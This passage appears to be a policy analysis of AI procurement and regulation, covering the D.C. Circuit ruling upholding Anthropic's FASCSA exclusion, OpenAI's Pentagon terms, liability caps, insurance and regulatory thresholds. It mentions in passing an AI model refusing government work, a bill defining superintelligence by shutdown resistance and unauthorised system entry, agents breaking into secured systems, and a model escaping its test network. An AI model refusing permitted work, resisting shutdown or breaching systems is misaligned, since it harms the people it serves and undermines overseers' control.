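The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require bad ones, as RedState's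 *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy.

The judges also weighed the evidence differently. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, says the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on a report that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Lin had discounted similar evidence. The agency in her case was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. An unnamed executive had asked about an operation, but Amodei then told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

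The government has a good argument about reliability. The America First Policy Institute backed the government in court, and its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A commander whose model refuses an order during a battle may lose soldiers while looking for a replacement. This is a strong reason not to use Claude in battle, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using it for the department's routine paperwork.

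The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies that restrict government use of their products.

For now, Anthropic's victory in California does not lift the exclusion under FASCSA. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once". Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer from the department tells them in writing to do so.

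On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample for a forecast.

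### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. It has published only extracts from the contract, so outsiders cannot check how the unpublished terms affect the published ones.

The published terms let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar it from letting a model independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve security-cleared staff.

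On paper, OpenAI got limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic. But its limit on weapons depends partly on a policy that the department can rewrite, while Anthropic's would not have changed with the policy. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI had just won the work his company lost, and its technical arrangements may be stronger than Anthropic's were. A developer that runs its model in the cloud can see and block more than one that hands over a copy.

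### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, two days after the department reaffirmed Anthropic's designation, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It requires national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe three other parts that affect suppliers:

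1. No company may disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval.
2. Agencies must bring in several competing suppliers quickly, so that they do not depend on one.
3. AI systems must be reliable, secure and controllable. Agencies will test them before use, monitor them and be able to disconnect them.

The memorandum therefore removes some safety terms and adds others. It takes away the supplier's power to suspend service, which was perhaps the fastest lawful way to stop the agent in the hospital example. The government keeps that power, which makes sense if its own staff notice a fault as quickly as the developer would. If the developer finds the fault first, the speed of the response depends on how soon an official approves the fix.

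The memorandum also forbids unlawful domestic surveillance and gives the department 90 days to revise its rules on autonomous weapons. The revision could change what OpenAI's contract allows without anyone amending the contract. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, notes that the memorandum does not settle who decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to write the limits into law. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out. He also asks how the United States gains from losing a leading AI company's technology.

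### Civilian buyers

White House guidance from April 2025 directs civilian agencies to keep control of government data and avoid depending on one supplier. Guidance from December 2025 requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The executive order behind the December guidance would make a supplier that broke those terms pay for removing its model.

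The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a broader clause in March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic. The clause would let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and stop the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. It would also forbid suppliers to train models on government data. Like the June memorandum, the draft would protect the government as a customer and give suppliers less say over how it uses their models.

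The European Commission has published model clauses that public bodies can add to contracts for AI. They require the supplier to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A city council could use them to get safeguards it might not think to ask for. But the clauses are voluntary, and a large developer may sell to a small council only on its own terms.

### What business customers sign

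Most companies have much less bargaining power than the Pentagon and accept a developer's published terms, though large customers can often negotiate better ones. The table summarises the standard American terms of two developers and one compute provider as of 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon Web Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | The service will broadly match its documentation | Sold "as is" | Sold "as is"; separate agreements give credits for some outages |
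| Limit on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same | The same, counting only the service at fault |
| Lost profits | Mostly excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Outsiders' claims that the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Mainly those over its misuse of the service or its own data | Much the same | Those over its use of the service |
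| Grounds for suspending service | Include security risks and breaches of policy | Much the same | Include security risks to Amazon or anyone else |

An indemnity is a promise to cover claims made against someone else. The suppliers' indemnities address a fear many customers had when they began using AI, that a writer or artist would sue them for copyright infringement. They do not cover claims from people the AI has injured. All three companies also have acceptable-use policies, which forbid breaking into other people's systems, among other things.

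Suppose a customer pays a developer $2m a year for an agent that manages its orders, and the agent makes a mistake that costs the customer $60m. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, the customer recovers $2m and bears the other $58m.

The real terms could give the customer even less. If $59m of the loss was lost profit, only the remaining $1m would count. If the mistake happened three months into the contract, when the customer had paid $500,000, the limit would be $500,000. The customer must also prove that the developer broke the contract, which is difficult when the developer sold the agent "as is" and warned that it makes mistakes. But OpenAI's limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a customer that could prove either might recover much more.

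The limit also weakens the developer's reason to take care. Suppose the developer could spend $100,000 a year to cut the chance of this loss from 1% to 0.5%. The customer's expected loss would fall by $300,000, but the developer's would fall by only $10,000. The precaution would pay for itself only if it protected more than ten such customers. Developers still have a reason to fix faults in a model that thousands of companies use, but much less reason to check how one customer has set up its agent.

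There is a fair case for limiting developers' liability in contracts between businesses. The developer does not know whether a customer will use the agent to sort emails or to place $60m of orders, and it charges the same price either way. The customer knows what is at stake and can add human checks, buy insurance or decide not to use the agent. Without a limit, the developer would have to charge every customer more to cover those who take the biggest risks.

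### People outside the contract

That argument does not apply to people who never agreed to the limit. The hospital in the break-in example could still sue in tort for its whole loss, but the contracts give it almost no basis for a claim. The developer promised the compute provider that it would not break into other people's systems, and only the provider can enforce that promise. Amazon's terms expressly give no rights to anyone who has not signed them. Hencely's contract claim against Fluor failed for a similar reason.

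An indemnity can decide who finally pays for harm. If a customer misuses an agent and injures someone, the victim may sue the developer, which can ask the customer to cover the cost. This gives customers a reason to be careful, but it helps the victim only if it brings in someone who can pay.

The suspension terms protect outsiders most, because they let Amazon cut off a customer whose activity endangers a third party. But Amazon has no duty to the third party to do so, and if it suspends a customer by mistake, it may lose that customer's business.

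### Insurance

Insurance can cover some of the losses that contracts don't require the developer to pay for. In the $60m example, the customer might insure its own loss, or require the developer to agree to a higher limit and carry enough insurance.

In 2026 some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Many ordinary liability policies don't mention AI, so customers have to argue that it is covered. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One excludes claims for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, and a narrower one excludes only defamation and similar claims. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a far broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. A company that renews its policy without reading it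 could therefore lose cover it thought it had.

Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began arranging cover through Lloyd's of London for customers whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has AI agents tested against its own standard before it arranges insurance for them.

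An insurer that examines an AI agent before covering it, and charges less for a safer one, acts as a kind of private inspector and loses money if it is too lenient. But it has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses it might have to pay for. If the policy limit is $50m, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a developer that might cause $50m of harm from one that might cause $50bn.

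Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for AI risks, though some of its sources put the figure much lower. The full $300m would pay for the $60m loss five times over, but for only 3% of the $10bn accident described earlier. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a large loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one developer's mistake. If a faulty update cost 1,000 customers $60m each, the total would be $60bn.

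The hospital would probably get money fastest from its own cyber insurance, which commonly covers outages caused by intruders. The insurer could then sue the developer, normally only for the amount it had paid out. An insurer has lawyers and experience of tracing attacks, so it may pursue a claim that a hospital or a patient would give up. The patient whose condition worsened would still need a separate claim.

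## Costs, surveys and the choice between too little and too much regulation

A regulator that reviews AI models or tests can err by letting a dangerous one go ahead or by blocking or burdening a safe one. Stricter rules usually lead to fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. The first kind is easier to notice, because a disaster has victims, whereas nobody can say which patients would have benefited from a model that came out a month late.

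### A thirty-day review

Suppose a new model would bring society benefits of $50m a day, and a review before release takes 30 days. The delay costs $1.5bn. If the model could cause a disaster costing $500bn, the review pays for itself when it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points, because 0.3% of $500bn is $1.5bn.

Whether reviewers can achieve this depends on how dangerous the model was before the review. If the chance of disaster without a review is 1%, they need to cut it by more than 30%. If it is 0.1%, even a perfect review saves only $0.5bn, which isn't worth the delay.

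The cost of delay also varies. If customers can use a competitor's similar model in the meantime, society loses much less than $50m a day, even if the developer loses all its sales. But a model that finds flaws in software might be worth far more than $50m a day to the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

Reviewing every model in the same way can be wasteful. Suppose developers release ten models in a year. One has a 2% chance of causing the disaster, the other nine are harmless, and a review would halve the danger. Reviewing all ten costs $15bn and saves $5bn. If officials instead spend one day checking each model and review only the dangerous one, they still save $5bn, at a cost of $2bn. But this depends on the quick check being accurate. If it misses the dangerous model one time in five and also flags two safe ones, the scheme costs about $4.7bn on average and saves only $4bn.

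### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs for frontier developers mostly count staff time, tests and paperwork, and leave out delay. Nearly all are forecasts by people who wanted stricter or looser rules.

The argument over the EU's AI Act began with a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the European Commission. DataGuidance, a legal news service, reported that the study put compliance at 17% of the cost of investing in AI. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31bn over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict rules on technology. His figures drew on the CEPS study and made headlines, after which CEPS (2021) published a response.

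ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) explains much of the disagreement. Mueller included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI already have one. Mueller also said the debate depended on what share of AI systems would count as high-risk. The 17% would be a heavy burden if it applied to all AI spending, but if it applied to only a tenth, the average across all AI spending would be 1.7%.

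DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, estimates the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3bn a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Over five years, that would be about half of Mueller's total.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) found a much smaller burden for developers of the largest models, between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in each model. The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules, priced a demanding draft article from the European Parliament instead of the final Act. It assumed five extra staff for three months or more at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, and a fixed €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €0.8m for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4m for one trained with 10^26.

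The percentages look small partly because The Future Society divided these sums by the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. Even if the true investment in the largest model were a tenth as big, compliance would still cost less than 1% of it.

American estimates are just as uncertain. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected at most 15 companies to report, which would mean about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

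*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applied the same method to a draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimated between 1,070 and 2,810 hours for the first year. Rinehart is right that official estimates are often careless, but a chatbot's estimates aren't based on experience of filling in the forms either. The draft also required outside audits, which New York later dropped. Even at the highest estimate, with lawyers doing all the work at $101 an hour (the rate in an official Californian assessment), the cost would be about $284,000, less than 0.06% of the $500m in revenue at which the RAISE Act's heaviest duties begin.

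These costs matter to a small company, and they add up when many governments impose them. For a frontier developer, delay matters much more than these costs. In the invented example, one hour's delay costs more than The Future Society's figure of €1.4m.

### What experts and voters support

The best-known survey of experts, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest. Jonas Schuett and his co-authors invited 92 people from AI laboratories, universities and civil society groups to rate 50 statements about what developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should commission outside audits of their models. The statements concerned the companies' own conduct, so the answers provide little evidence of support for government licences.

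The public also favours rules. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In an exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

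Support for a rule does not prove that it works. Someone who tells a pollster that safety matters more than speed gives up nothing by saying so, and may feel differently when a useful product arrives late. An expert who supports audits may mean anything from a quick outside test to full access. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it would count voters who were worried only about electricity bills. Schuett and his co-authors chose whom to invite, and 41 of those invited did not reply. Polls are better evidence of whether a rule would survive the next election.

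### Drawing the line

Lawmakers have several ways to limit one mistake without causing too many of the other.

| Method | Law or bill | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | EU AI Act: 10^25 operations | Misses small models that gain dangerous abilities in other ways |
| Revenue threshold | New York's RAISE Act: $500m | Misses a rich laboratory that sells very little |
| Capability threshold | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress | Needs reliable tests; may cover more models than its sponsors meant |
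| Duties that grow with risk | EU AI Act: separate duties for high-risk uses and the largest models | Officials put a dangerous system in a lenient category |
| Expiry date | House draft of June 2026: three years of pre-emption | Comes too late, or removes a rule that was working |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act | Officials act on weak evidence, or wait until the harm is done |
| Safe harbour | EU AI Act: companies that meet an official European standard are presumed to comply | Protects a company that meets an outdated standard |

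New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers based on their spending on computing power, then agreed to use revenue instead (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had warned that rules based on computing costs would catch harmless systems and miss smaller risky ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. A revenue threshold, however, can miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors and trains a dangerous model before it has many customers.

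An early version of the RAISE Act also covered smaller models derived from large ones by distillation (training one model on another's output). California instead counts the computing power used for later modifications toward its threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Without either clause, a developer could put most of a frontier model's abilities into a model that falls below the threshold.

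The EU's AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations or cover one below it (METR, 2026). A developer can also submit evidence that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission makes the final decision (Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*).

That discretion makes the law less predictable but harder to evade. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that compliance costs combined with heavy fines encourage companies to redesign systems to fall outside the AI Act while obeying the letter of the law. An official who isn't bound by the number can prevent some of this.

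Capability thresholds track the danger most closely but are hard to write. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems in July, so if a model had to meet only one of these criteria, the bill might cover models that people already use.

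Emergency orders work best when they are short. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that found California's law inadequate, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that an order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would have to find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

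A three-day halt costs $150m in the invented example, so it pays if it lowers the probability of disaster by just 0.03 percentage points. Officials can therefore act on a suspicion for three days, but should need much better evidence to continue. The order would remain in force while the court decided, up to a fixed limit that ARI does not specify. If that limit were 60 days, a halt based on weak evidence could still cost $3bn.

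ARI would also end its whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at the evidence again, but useful protections could lapse because Congress was deadlocked over something else.

### Rules for the previous crisis

Any threshold can go out of date. Percy (2012), in *Regulating the private security industry*, argues that rules for security contractors repeatedly went out of date because governments were "regulating the last war". The UN began discussing a treaty against mercenaries in 1980, after freelance soldiers had tried to overthrow several African governments. The treaty took effect in 2001. By then organised companies had replaced most of those soldiers, and Angola, which had signed the treaty, had hired one such company, Executive Outcomes.

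Britain published its options for regulating private military companies in 2002. After the Iraq war began the next year, the industry turned to guarding people and buildings for powerful states, and the Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct were designed for that work. Percy warned that companies were already moving into protecting ships from pirates and guarding or even delivering humanitarian aid, which the rules hardly addressed. The distribution of food under armed guard in Gaza in 2025 supports her warning.

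The computing threshold for AI only partly fits her argument. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 inspired the American thresholds. Two months after the order, The Future Society counted no private model above 10^26 operations and only two above 10^25, so the number was set for future models. But the decision to measure computing power reflected how developers had mainly improved their models until then, which was by using more of it in training. Developers soon found another way to improve them, with models such as o1-mini.

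Percy's argument applies better to the definitions of harm. California wrote its reporting rule mainly for deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but the incidents of 2026 were break-ins that killed nobody. Congress is now considering bills about break-ins, including the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. These two bills could help the hospital in the running example, but the next serious incident may not involve hacking.

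Vague rules would last longer, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that rules need to be specific to mean anything. Percy proposes that governments decide in advance which jobs private companies should do. For AI, a government could ban anyone from letting an agent practise hacking on a network with any route to the internet. That rule does not depend on the size of the model, so it would apply equally to a small model in 2030. But it would stop some harmless research, so officials would need a way to grant exceptions.

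### Europe's extra sixteen months

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and education moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a postponement.

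There was a good reason to wait, because the official technical standards were late and companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what was required of them. By DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3bn a year, a sixteen-month delay would save companies at most €4.4bn, and probably much less, because many had already begun preparing. But faulty systems might harm people in the meantime, and nobody has a comparable estimate of their losses.

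The delay does not apply to the safety duties for the largest models. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have had to follow it since August 2025. According to the European Commission, the package also simplifies some paperwork and puts the AI Office in charge of more systems built on general-purpose models.

### One federal law or many state laws

In the United States, the argument over excessive regulation is mostly about federal pre-emption of state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state laws without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither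 the president nor a federal agency has the power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original.

CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. About $561bn of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumption about how much those laws slow adoption.

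The industry has a better argument about conflicting rules, because a company cannot resolve a conflict between them by obeying the strictest law. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told a panel in December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

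Frontier AI laws conflict much less. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's deadline for reporting incidents a marked departure from California's, but a developer can usually meet both by following the shorter one.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah on the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy". States can test whether a rule is workable. Illinois, for example, kept the compulsory audits that California and New York removed from their bills. But comparing states can't easily show whether audits reduce harm, because the same few developers operate in all of them and there is no separate group of unaudited companies.

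OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress adopt the main ideas of the state laws and then pre-empt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the federal tests and assessors meant to replace them might take years to develop. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

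A House draft that month limited pre-emption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia considers even that too long, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft with Jay Obernolte, now wants the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the change, that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and that Trahan may proceed without him.

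Someone would still have to decide which law is weaker. A state might require reports within 72 hours but only about deaths, while the federal law allowed 15 days but covered every break-in. ARI would compare the laws one duty at a time, so obeying the federal rule would satisfy the state's rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

### Who decides when time runs out

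Critics of compulsory review before release can accept that AI is dangerous and still object to the delay. If other public models can already do the same things, waiting protects nobody and keeps the new model from people who would use it for defence. Rinehart adds that developers increasingly rely on filters and monitoring outside the model, so a test of the model alone may measure the wrong thing. Officials also have a personal reason to be too strict, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will hardly notice a benefit that arrived late. These objections are strong when a model is only slightly better than its competitors, but much weaker when it can do something dangerous that no other public model can.

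ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments, and that no outside standard stopped them. ARI therefore wants the government to set minimum standards, test models before release and examine developers itself until there are enough good private auditors. Developers would pay those auditors through a fund run by the regulator, much like the one in the Gujarat experiment.

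This would address several of the failures described in earlier sections, but could be expensive when the government is wrong. ARI would not allow safety margins to fall below their previous level, so a standard based on an exaggerated fear would be hard to relax. ARI also suggests halting development or deployment while the two sides dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, which would cost $1.5bn a month in the invented example.

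Leading developers disagree about what should happen if reviewers object or run out of time. OpenAI's proposal would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed their deadline. A dangerous model could therefore be released without a finished evaluation if the agency was short of staff. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. It would need limits on how long officials could take.

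Neither default is right in every case. After the first 30 days, another day of testing costs $50m and is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points. Reviewers can seldom justify another day if they have found nothing in a month, but they probably can if they have just watched a model break out of its test network.
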